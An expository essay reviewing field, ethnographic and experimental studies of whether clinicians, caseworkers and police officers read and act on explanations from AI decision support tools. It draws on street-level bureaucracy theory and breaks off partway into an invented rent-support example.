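# Field and ethnographic studies of explanation in deployed AI decision support

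## Explanations in working tools and how they are studied

A decision support tool is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Hospitals use these tools to identify patients who may be getting worse, child-welfare agencies use them to sort reports of neglect, and companies use them to rank job applicants. Some tools also show reasons for their output, and researchers have studied a number of these in the workplace to find out what staff do with the reasons.

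In an invented case, a nurse starts her shift at seven in the evening with 22 patients. Her screen shows a score from 0 to 100 for each one, which ranks them by their predicted chance of needing intensive care within a day. Most scores are in the teens. One man, a day after bowel surgery, has a score of 81, up from 34 at noon. When she walked past his bed just now, he was sitting up and talking. The hospital requires nurses to call the doctor on duty when a score is 80 or above, but the doctor is busy with an admission.

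An explanation might show her that most of the rise comes from one breathing rate of 32, entered at three o'clock. She could then count the patient's breaths and correct the entry if she finds 18, or call the doctor if she finds 30. Designers tend to have this use in mind, where the explanation helps the worker tell a good output from a bad one. But she may not have time to read it, or she may have already made up her mind at the bedside. She may want the breathing rate mainly because the doctor will ask why she is calling. It is also possible that the screen shows only the number, with no explanation.

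The number is a risk score, which ranks a case by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. It is not an explanation, because a score of 81 gives her no reason to believe it is right. An explanation is information offered to show why a tool gave its output, and the explanation display is the part of the screen that shows this information, by default or after a click. The soup is information outside the model, which means that she knows about it but the tool does not receive it. If she does not phone, she has made an override, a decision that departs from what the tool recommends. Her decision counts as an override only because the hospital's rule ties the score to an action, since a score of 81 is not a recommendation by itself.

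### What the screen can show

The simplest display shows only the score, such as "81", perhaps in red. A ranked list of factors would add something like "breathing rate 32, oxygen level 91%, age 74". Developers often compute such lists with SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory that gives each input a share of the prediction. These shares, added to the average score, equal the patient's score. If the average patient on the ward scores 20, breathing rate might add 38 points, oxygen level 14 and age 9, for a total of 81. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed sixteen studies of hospital staff and found that most of the tools used SHAP or another measure of how strongly each input affects the output.

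A share measures how much an input contributed to the prediction, but that input may not be what is making the patient ill. When two inputs are correlated, as breathing rate and oxygen level often are, the credit can shift from one to the other between patients, or after developers retrain the model. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, which proposes putting a score and its factors on an emergency department's patient board, warns of both problems and adds that clinicians may mistake the list for a definitive justification.

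For images, the usual counterpart is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output, such as a red patch at the base of the left lung on a chest X-ray. The radiologist can see which region mattered but has to work out what the finding is. A written reason explains the output in a sentence, such as "High risk because breathing rate has risen from 18 to 32 since noon while oxygen has fallen". This is close to what a nurse would say on the phone, so it is the easiest form of explanation to pass on, and probably the easiest to accept unchecked.

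Many products on the market offer none of this. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed the public summaries of 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. The largest group offered no explanation. Triage products, which flag a scan for earlier reading without marking it, made up 59% of the total. Products that did offer an explanation mostly showed a location, such as a box or a heatmap. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar images from its training data. The count may overstate how many products explain their output, because it treats a box around a lesion as an explanation when the box could equally be considered part of the output. It also covers products cleared for sale, and doesn't show which ones hospitals put into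 use.

### Four fates of an explanation

Explanations can fall short of their intended use in four ways: the tool may not provide one, the worker may not click to open it, the worker may read it without it affecting the decision, or the worker may use it for a purpose other than judging the output.

The research is hardest to interpret when a tool gives no explanation. A radiologist who dismisses a flag from a triage product that gives no explanation has rejected an output, not ignored an explanation. The two are easy to confuse because much of the literature counts responses to alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Unless one knows what each alert displayed, such a figure is not evidence of how clinicians respond to explanations. Summaries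 of these studies should not report that staff ignored an explanation when the tool gave none.

It is hard to establish that someone read an explanation without being affected by it. In a test of a nurse-scheduling prototype, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations drew participants' eyes away from the shift plan they were deciding about, but did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. An experimenter can establish this by comparing against a condition without explanations, which is usually not available on a ward. If a nurse there reads the factor list and then does what she had already meant to do, an observer can see that she read it and what she decided, but has to guess what she would have decided without it.

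The most common of the other purposes is probably communicating with someone else. Emergency physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* valued a risk estimate as something they could give to patients and consultants. That estimate was a score, but clinicians also pass on reasons. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies of tools for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) in which lists of individual risk factors helped clinicians explain results to patients. When the listener can question the decision, as a supervisor or a court can, the worker is using the explanation to justify the decision to others. These uses are legitimate, but they mean that a worker may value an explanation highly without ever using it to test the tool.

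Staff also describe using explanations as designers intended. Across sixteen studies, Van Dort and colleagues found that health professionals mostly used explanations to validate outputs. But only four of the studies looked at a deployed tool, meaning one already used on real cases in ordinary work. In the others, staff commented on a prototype or a system that was not yet live, and how people use an explanation when asked to look at it may not reflect how they use it in routine work.

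### From the WHY command to the migraine clinic

The idea that an advice-giving program should offer reasons is about fifty years old, and it started as a convenience for programmers. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, used if-then rules taken from specialists to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code to help him find faults. At weekly meetings, the MYCIN group saw that showing the same rule in English would give physicians a partial justification for the program's questions.

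The command later became two, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (a weight of 0.8) for one particular family of bacteria. The program drew these explanations from a tree of goals and subgoals that it recorded as it ran. Each further WHY moved one step up the tree, towards the identity of the organism, while HOW moved down to the grounds for any fact on the list. One of the three facts was based on the user's own answer to an earlier question.

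Neither command could give the medical reason behind a rule. Users who wanted a summary of several rules had to set the level of detail by adding a number to WHY, and *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* reports that they rarely did this.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five reasons for building explanation into a system: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It argues that physicians must understand advice, and sometimes need persuading, because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on it. Persuading a physician is a different aim from helping one catch the program's mistakes, but the two have been confused ever since. The MYCIN group also surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the top requirement for an acceptable system, though this was a stated preference. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review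 of the field, describes the early expert systems as mostly research systems that never went into practical use, so there was little practical use to observe.

In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe joined a three-year project to build a computer system that would explain migraine to patients, and she went to observe the people it was meant for. The system took a patient's history before the visit, then produced an information sheet and answered follow-up questions afterwards. Forsythe co-authored *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995), which describes the fieldwork. The team spent 70 hours observing visits at seven neurology sites around Pittsburgh, taped 36 of the encounters and interviewed twelve people with migraine outside the clinic. From this they compiled a list of 166 things that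 patients wanted to know.

The designers had expected patients to want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and how the drugs work, and neurologists had told them the same. They had also expected patients to know little. Forsythe (1992), in *Using ethnography to build a working system*, already reported after the first year that the data called such assumptions into question. Patients had a lot of practical knowledge, and the textbook information concerned them least. They worried most about whether their symptoms meant a stroke or a brain tumour, a fear they tended not to raise with the doctor. The team redesigned the system to address that fear for every user.

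Other assumptions survived the fieldwork. Forsythe later wrote a much harsher chapter on the hidden cultural assumptions in the same system. *Necessary Reading*, Ferguson's 2002 notice of her collected papers, quotes and summarises it. The team had two physicians from the migraine clinic and no nurses, although the nurses saw more of the patients and had more experience of teaching them. Four team members had migraine themselves. They told Forsythe privately how little medicine had done for them, but let the physicians speak for all patients in meetings. The builders also left out the possibility that domestic violence caused many of the women's migraines, though the interviews suggested it. This is one participant's view of her colleagues, reported by an admirer, but an observer is unlikely to be wrong about who was on the team and who kept quiet.

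The migraine system was a prototype for patients, not a deployed decision support tool, but its lesson still applies. An explanation answers a question that its designer assumed the user would have. Forsythe (1995), in *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System*, argued that builders had made far more progress with systems that hold a dialogue than with finding out what people want to know. The Pittsburgh team also made an assumption about clinicians. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that health workers mainly want to check how a system reached its recommendation, but their fieldwork, on talk between doctors and patients, did not test this.

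### Kinds of evidence

Researchers who want to test it have four kinds of evidence to draw on: experiments, observation with interviews, records, and field trials.

In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees an explanation, and can therefore attribute differences between the groups to it. Participants usually work on past or made-up cases, with no patient waiting and no supervisor to answer to. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment and ends with the question of how to find out when users would take an interest in an explanation in the real world.

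Observation can show how a worker uses the screen and what else she consults. The most thorough form is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among people at work, watching them, talking with them and reading documents. In contextual inquiry, which is shorter, a researcher watches a worker do the job and asks questions during it. *Studying technology use as social practice* gives an example from a hospital that had installed a commercial system for ordering treatment. The system had been tested extensively before release, but during a child's emergency admission, staff could not get around its built-in safety restrictions. The designers had missed the order in which staff entered their parts of the work, and the electronic steps took about ten times as long as speaking or writing. Interviews add the worker's own account, including her mental model, which is what she believes,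 rightly or wrongly, about how the tool works. They are weaker evidence of what she did, though people may also behave differently when a researcher is watching.

Override records and usage logs cover thousands of cases and can show how often staff departed from a recommendation or opened an explanation, but not whether they read it. Researchers can also use these data to calculate adherence, the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendations. A nurse who calls the doctor as recommended counts as adherent even if they would have called anyway, so high adherence does not show that the tool caused the match.

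A field trial compares real cases handled with and without a tool, or with and without its explanations, ideally assigned at random. It comes closest to showing whether the tool or its explanations make a difference in practice, but it may not show why. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* reports a trial, with 76 patients, of a score that predicts the risk of losing a transplanted kidney. The model ranked patients' risk accurately, at 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the trial found no benefit. In a survey afterwards, one physician reported using the score all the time, and the others reported using it 0 to 30% of the time. Without the survey, the result would have suggested that the score itself didn't help, when most of the physicians had hardly used it.

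## What controlled experiments found about explanations

In most experiments on explanations, participants work through prepared cases, often short written descriptions called vignettes. Every case includes an AI output, and an explanation is added for some participants or some cases. Researchers then compare decisions made with and without explanations. They measure either accuracy (the share of cases participants got right) or adherence (how closely participants followed the AI output). They usually use adherence when nobody knows the right answer, as with many treatment decisions.

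Suppose a researcher turned the nurse's evening on the ward into such an experiment. The nurse would see the man with the score of 81 on a screen, and would have to look at his case and decide about him before the next one appeared. She would have no other patients to see to. She could not walk over and count his breaths, and she would know that he was sitting up and talking only if the researcher had written it into the case. No doctor would ask why she was calling. The researcher would also have chosen how often the AI was wrong and put the explanation on the screen for her.

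An experiment needs most of these restrictions. If some nurses could examine the patient and others could not, a difference between the groups might come from the examination rather than the explanation. But the restrictions also remove most of what makes the decision hard on a ward. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) and still described the practical value of explanations as insufficiently validated in real-world settings.

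### Catching bad advice

Regulators share the designers' hope that explanations will help professionals catch bad advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. In an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can do this.

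One experiment recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them got explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Two vignettes had no AI predictions, to set a baseline, and six included them. According to Physician's Weekly, three of those six showed predictions from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased.

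One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its explanation, a heatmap on the chest X-ray, highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points when heatmaps explained its output, so the explanations added about 1.5 points. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover, even though explanations are meant to help in this situation.

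Adding an explanation to a sound model's predictions also brought a small gain in brain imaging. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second rise was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, at low risk of bias, and this was one of them.

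Accuracy figures don't show why the heatmaps failed. The clinicians may not have looked at them, or may not have understood that a bright collarbone meant the model was using signs of the patient's age. To examine whether physicians look at explanations, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, 2024). Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The suite had a mannequin to examine, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physician prescribed fluids and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), then saw an AI recommendation surrounded by four explanations on a large screen, and could change the prescribed doses. In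 two of the six cases, the AI recommended dangerously high or low doses.

The physicians noticed the unsafe advice. They made an average of 962 eye fixations on the AI screen in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones. But nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians also rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, presumably because they knew the doses were wrong.

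Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, with 19 physicians, was too small to detect a modest difference. They also showed the same four explanations for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a physician who read them closely would have found no new warning when the advice was unsafe. I would therefore treat the result as weak evidence about whether a good explanation could help, and somewhat better evidence about where physicians look when a recommendation alarms them.

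Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. In the online experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner and colleagues asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants got no explanation. The others saw which facts had mattered most, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

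When the AI disagreed with participants' first choice, text and bar-chart explanations made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer. The odds of switching were about six and a half times as high with text as with no explanation, though the margin of error ran from two to more than twenty. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and almost as often (73%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Across all 283 participants in the analysis, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's accuracy alone.

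Spillner and colleagues call this unplanned analysis exploratory, and their participants were not experts in student support. But the result fits an earlier finding, cited by Nagendran and colleagues, that advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, and that the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference.

### Liking an explanation and acting on it

Explanations tend to be rated more favourably in experiments that collect participants' opinions than in experiments that record what they do. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) collected both in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. Over Zoom, 24 intensive-care clinicians from one US hospital system reviewed the records of four real patients with sepsis and thought aloud while deciding on fluids and vasopressors. The AI recommendations they saw came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known research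 model that had never been tested prospectively in a hospital. The researchers deliberately chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians usually did.

Every participant decided the first case without AI and the second with a plain recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the model. The fourth case replaced that chart with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's estimate of their value and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each one.

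Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with the plain recommendation. However, they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw. In the cases without AI, a third of their decisions matched the recommendation. With only 24 decisions per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect on adherence. The explanations always came later in the session, so some of the rise in ratings may have come from clinicians getting used to the screen.

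In recordings of clinicians thinking aloud, seven ignored the AI throughout. Three took the whole recommendation when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were confident, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, which means taking one part of a recommendation and changing or postponing the rest. One of them, advised to give fluids and a vasopressor, planned to start with the fluids and add the vasopressor if there was no response within a couple of hours. A measure that counts only full matches would record this as a rejection, although the clinician largely agreed.

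The explanations did change some of these decisions. One clinician had wanted to restart a vasopressor, saw from the treatment chart that very few others had done so, and gave fluids instead. Another looked at the chart of measurements and went against the AI because they could not understand why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, should lead to fluids and not a vasopressor.

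That chart could not have answered the clinician's question because it explained a different step of the model from the one the clinician doubted. The model sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements, then recommends for each group the treatment with the best estimated outcome. The chart showed why the patient belonged to a group, but the clinician wanted to know why that group should get fluids.

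Ratings were also a poor guide in Nagendran and colleagues' simulation-suite experiment. Physicians gave the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations. The experiment was small, but the finding matters beyond it because many evaluations rely on usefulness ratings, which are easy to collect.

A study of police officers found a similar pattern in trust. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) surveyed 124 Dutch officers, who completed 294 vignettes about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each vignette, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. Interviews had shown which place officers would pick by themselves. The study randomly varied whether the AI recommended that place or the other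 one, and whether it gave a reason. For example, when the AI recommended the place officers would pick for the robbery, the reason was that robbers often flee by the highway.

Officers placed more trust in advice that matched their professional judgement, and they were more likely to follow advice they trusted more. Giving reasons had no significant effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in advice that matched their judgement was 5.26 without a reason and 5.25 with one. For advice that did not match, it was 4.73 without a reason and 4.98 with one. One would expect reasons to help most there, because the officer needs persuading, but with this many officers a gap of that size could easily be chance. Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might find a small effect, but doubt that it would matter much in practice. They did not score the officers' choices as right or wrong,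 so the experiment cannot show whether the trust was deserved.

In a later experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing system with explanations in text, pictures or both. The combined form raised the officers' stated trust but did not lead to better decisions. None of the forms helped people trust the system appropriately.

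Clinicians still ask for explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care between February and July 2024, and showed them a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind each alert. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and expected them to matter less as users got to know a tool. They also saw two conflicting lists of factors for the same alert, each from a different explanation method. The disagreement did not worry them much, provided that the alert itself was accurate.

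These preferences come from people who said they had never used an AI-driven decision support tool. Eleven had used simpler, rule-based tools and three had used no computerised tool, so their view that explanations matter less with experience is a prediction about themselves. The condition they attached to conflicting explanations is also hard to meet in practice. Every alert in the interviews was correct, but a nurse on shift does not yet know whether an alert is correct and may want the explanation for that reason.

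### Whether laboratories missed non-use

Experiments can show that people disregard explanations, even though participants have to look at the case. Sivaraman and colleagues found seven clinicians who were swayed by neither the recommendations nor the charts. In three of the 21 decisions these clinicians made with AI, they did not mention the recommendation, although it was clearly marked and they knew it was there.

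Spillner and colleagues found by accident that participants often didn't use the explanations. They had designed their experiment to study trust and had assumed that everyone would read them. To filter out careless participants, they hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of those who had already passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

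The hidden instruction probably exaggerates the problem. It was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues later concluded that they had hidden it too well. The people who missed it seem to have skipped the explanation when they had no reason to doubt the answer. They were not simply careless, since quick final choices were at least as accurate as slow ones. Skipping the explanation in such cases is reasonable, but it means they would also miss an error they shared with the AI.

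Other researchers have allowed for inattention without measuring it. Selten and colleagues kept officers in their sample whether or not they had concentrated, reasoning that officers using a real system would not always concentrate either. This makes the average effect more realistic but does not show which officers skipped the explanations.

Experiments have recorded at least one of the four fates, the explanation that someone reads without effect, and have come close to recording explanations that nobody reads. They could not record an explanation panel that stays closed during a real shift. In the experiments that Jabbour, Sivaraman, Nagendran, Selten and Spillner led, the researchers put the explanation on the screen themselves, so participants did not have to open it while dealing with interruptions. Participants often spent five seconds on it when they had nothing else to do and were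 being paid for the task. Ward staff might spend less time on it because they are busy, or more because the patient is real.

The experiments also could not record what people do when they doubt the advice and can check it. Eleven of Sivaraman and colleagues' 24 clinicians said a useful next step would be to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see how the circulation responds or by using bedside ultrasound. One said this would yield one or two pieces of better data than the algorithm had. If that is right, many clinicians would settle a disagreement with the AI by examining the patient and might never need the explanation. Physicians in the simulation suite could examine a mannequin, which is closer to a bedside check than a vignette allows. But Nagendran and colleagues note that these physicians could not watch a patient over time or discuss the case with colleagues.

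The participants also answered to nobody, so they had no need to justify their decisions. Such an experiment will therefore show no effect from an explanation even if, at work, the same person would have read it out on the phone or copied it into the notes. Selten and colleagues mention a related gap, which is that officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly, and they recommend field experiments. Nagendran and colleagues are more doubtful about field experiments, arguing that the features missing from a simulation make a real hospital nearly impossible to standardise, so an experiment there would need a prohibitively large sample.

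Finally, these experiments were short. Sivaraman and colleagues' sessions lasted 20 to 50 minutes and Nagendran and colleagues' about an hour, and participants in both were using the tool for the first time. Only months of ordinary use can show whether people stop reading explanations once they know a tool, as the Australian clinicians expected.

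## Street-level bureaucracy theory and frontline discretion

The laboratory experiments left out the other cases waiting for attention and the people who may later question a decision. The political science theory in Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) addresses both. The book is about American teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats because they deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion, the freedom to choose among the decisions that the rules allow. Many of the people who now use decision support tools do the jobs he described, though he was not writing about such tools.

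### How routines become policy

Lipsky's argument starts with frontline workers' shortage of time. In one court he cites, 72% of cases took a minute or less. A police officer breaking up a bar fight cannot find out who started it, so he arrests both people. More staff would not solve the problem for long, because demand for a free service grows as soon as the service can meet it, and workers who finish early get more cases. If Lipsky is right, a tool that saves a caseworker half an hour a day will not leave her half an hour to read explanations.

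The goals of the work are also unclear. A welfare office is supposed to help people in need and to hold down spending, and its rules rarely settle which matters more in a given case. Zacka (2018), who did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, found that public service agencies often receive vague and conflicting directives. Since managers cannot easily measure whether a worker has served someone well, they tend to push workers to handle more cases.

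Finally, cases vary in ways that no rulebook can anticipate, and adding rules does not necessarily help. Lipsky writes that welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones.

Workers in this position cannot do the job as their training describes it, so they develop routines. Lipsky reports a study by Carl Hosticka of two legal services offices, where lawyers were supposed to respond to each client's situation but began with a general form and then moved to a second one that the office secretary had picked as most likely to fit the case. In an average interview of 35 minutes, lawyers interrupted clients 10.4 times and clients interrupted lawyers 3.8 times. The forms limited what the lawyers could find out, so most clients seemed to have standard problems, which made the forms look adequate.

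The last step in the argument is that these routines "effectively become the public policies" that citizens meet. In Boston, housing inspectors had to make several attempts to reach a tenant who had complained, a rule meant to protect tenants. Some inspectors learned to telephone when the tenant was likely to be out, or to miss the appointed time. They could drop the case after three failed visits, so in effect the policy for tenants who worked during the day was not to inspect.

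Lipsky does not attribute this to laziness. He thought most street-level bureaucrats were trying to do a good job in some form. Chang and Brewer (2022) stress in their review that he saw discretion as a way for workers to cope with dilemmas, not to pursue their own preferences. In his own cases, though, workers' preferences also affect how they use discretion.

### Discretion as remedy and as favouritism

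US Veterans Administration hospitals were once barred from treating outpatients, except for people about to be admitted. Doctors put patients who needed treatment but not a bed on the pre-admission list, and few of them were admitted. When the agency allowed outpatient care, one hospital's list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved directly from the list to the new programme. The doctors had apparently been using the exception to get round a rule that was bad for their patients.

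Boston's housing authority adopted a rule in 1968 to integrate its housing projects by race, but the plan failed. Under the rule, staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to keep favouring the elderly, poor white applicants they had traditionally served. They told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies and handled everyone else's applications routinely. Files often went missing, and an employee could help an applicant just by finding the right one.

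The doctors and the housing staff both stretched exceptions for people they thought deserved them. A manager who abolishes exceptions will stop both groups from doing this. Lipsky also expects unequal treatment even where staff are not especially prejudiced, because overloaded workers need a quick way to sort people and common stereotypes supply one. Experience can then seem to confirm the stereotype, as when police watch black teenagers more closely and therefore arrest more of them.

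A caseworker may override a score because she knows something it doesn't reflect or because she likes the claimant. The record can look the same in both cases, so a count of overrides may not distinguish them.

The doctors' list also resembles what researchers on decision tools call symbolic compliance, which means using a tool as required without letting it affect the decision. For example, a worker opens the score only because the software won't let her continue otherwise, then does what she had already planned.

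Workers sometimes deny that they have any discretion. Lipsky's example is the official who tells a client "It's the law" when an exception was possible. This protects the official from the client's pressure and from the thought that he could have done more. A worker who uses a risk score can give a similar answer by telling the client, "The system flagged you."

### From the street to the screen

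Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Two decades later, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described Dutch agencies that had largely automated such decisions.

Officials in the student grants department used to decide who received a grant and how much. They sometimes had to estimate the income of a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials did little more than accept or reject what the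 computer proposed, though they were still formally responsible for assessing each application.

Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer made the decision. Later, students began to enter their own data, and other agencies' databases supplied details such as income. In the emerging system-level bureaucracy, an official looked at a case only if the citizen complained or objected. Speeding fines were also automated. A police officer used to be able to let a driver off with a warning. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera records the number plate and a central agency sends a fixed fine. A driver who can prove that a road sign was missing no longer gets a reduction.

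Someone still had to decide how the software would define a vague term, and Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal staff and IT experts had become the new equivalents of the street-level bureaucrats. They give the example of the rules on students' travel expenses, which were turned into an algorithm before a court found that the designers had misread the rules. A misreading built into the software affects every applicant, rather than only the people on one official's caseload.

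Decision support tools resemble the screen-level grants office of the early 1980s, where a computer proposed a decision and a person kept the formal power to make it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson which found that decisions were legally much better when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three arrangements for the rule of law.

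Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, apply Lipsky's idea to software. They define street-level algorithms as those that make decisions about people in the gap between a general policy and a particular case. A human official who meets a new kind of case can consider the rule's purpose and refine the rule before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies its existing criteria, which can at best be corrected after someone notices a mistake. Suppose a flood destroys the payroll records of a town's largest employer. A caseworker can see on the first claim that missing payslips no longer suggest hidden income, but a model will keep counting them as a sign of it until its developers change the model. A caseworker who reads "payslips missing" in the model's explanation could notice the problem.

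The sociologist Michel Crozier offers another way to locate discretion. In the French tobacco factories he studied, rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns, and maintenance workers had unusual power because only they could fix the machines. Scholars have since extended his reasoning to algorithms, treating an algorithm as a kind of impersonal rule and expecting discretion to concentrate wherever people remain uncertain about how it works. In a benefits office, that could be with the analyst who sets the threshold for a flag, or with the clerk who has learned which entry lowers a score. On this view, an explanation display can also shift discretion, because it can give the clerk knowledge that only the analyst had before.

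### Who takes the blame

Keeping a person in charge of an automated system also leaves someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

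A caseworker with a risk score is in a similar position. She signs the decision but did not build the model and usually cannot inspect it. People can blame her for not using her judgement if she follows a wrong score, or for ignoring a warning if she overrides a correct one. Wrongly overriding the score is probably riskier for her, because a score she follows stays on file as a reason she shares with the agency, while the reason for an override is hers alone. We would therefore expect her to follow the tool when in doubt, and to want something in writing when she doesn't.

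An explanation can supply that writing, but it can also count against the worker. If the software records that she opened a panel listing a warning sign, she cannot later say she did not know about it. So some workers may have a reason to leave the panel closed even when they have time to read it.

### When an explanation is worth reading

Lipsky's theory implies that frontline workers will read explanations when doing so saves them time or protects them, and skip them otherwise, although he did not write about explanations himself. Reading one takes the worker's time. If it reveals that the output is wrong, most of the benefit goes to the client, while the worker has to sort out a problem she could have left alone. An explanation saves her time if it shows her which entry to check or gives her a sentence she can use in a letter. It protects her if a supervisor or a court may ask why she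 did what she did.

Designers expect a worker to read the explanation when she doubts the output, but street-level bureaucracy theory implies that she will read it when she thinks someone will ask about her decision. These motives are hard to separate because a strange output both raises doubts and invites questions. A researcher would need a case where only one of them changes, such as an office that starts requiring written reasons for following a score as well as for overriding it. If staff then open many more explanations although the tool is no less accurate than before, that would support the theory.

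Lipsky's workers do not act only to protect themselves, so the prediction needs amending. They cannot make a special effort for every client, but they often make one for a few. A worker may therefore study an explanation closely for a client she has decided to help.

### An invented claim for rent support

Suppose a caseworker in a city office that pays emergency rent support has 45 claims to settle in a day. Calls and meetings leave her six hours, or eight minutes per claim. A tool scores each claim from 0 to 100 on how likely the claimant is to have misstated their income. At 70 or above, the office advises her to hold the payment and ask for documents. She can pay anyway if she enters a reason, and her supervisor reads these reasons every month. One click opens a panel with the three factors that raised the score most.

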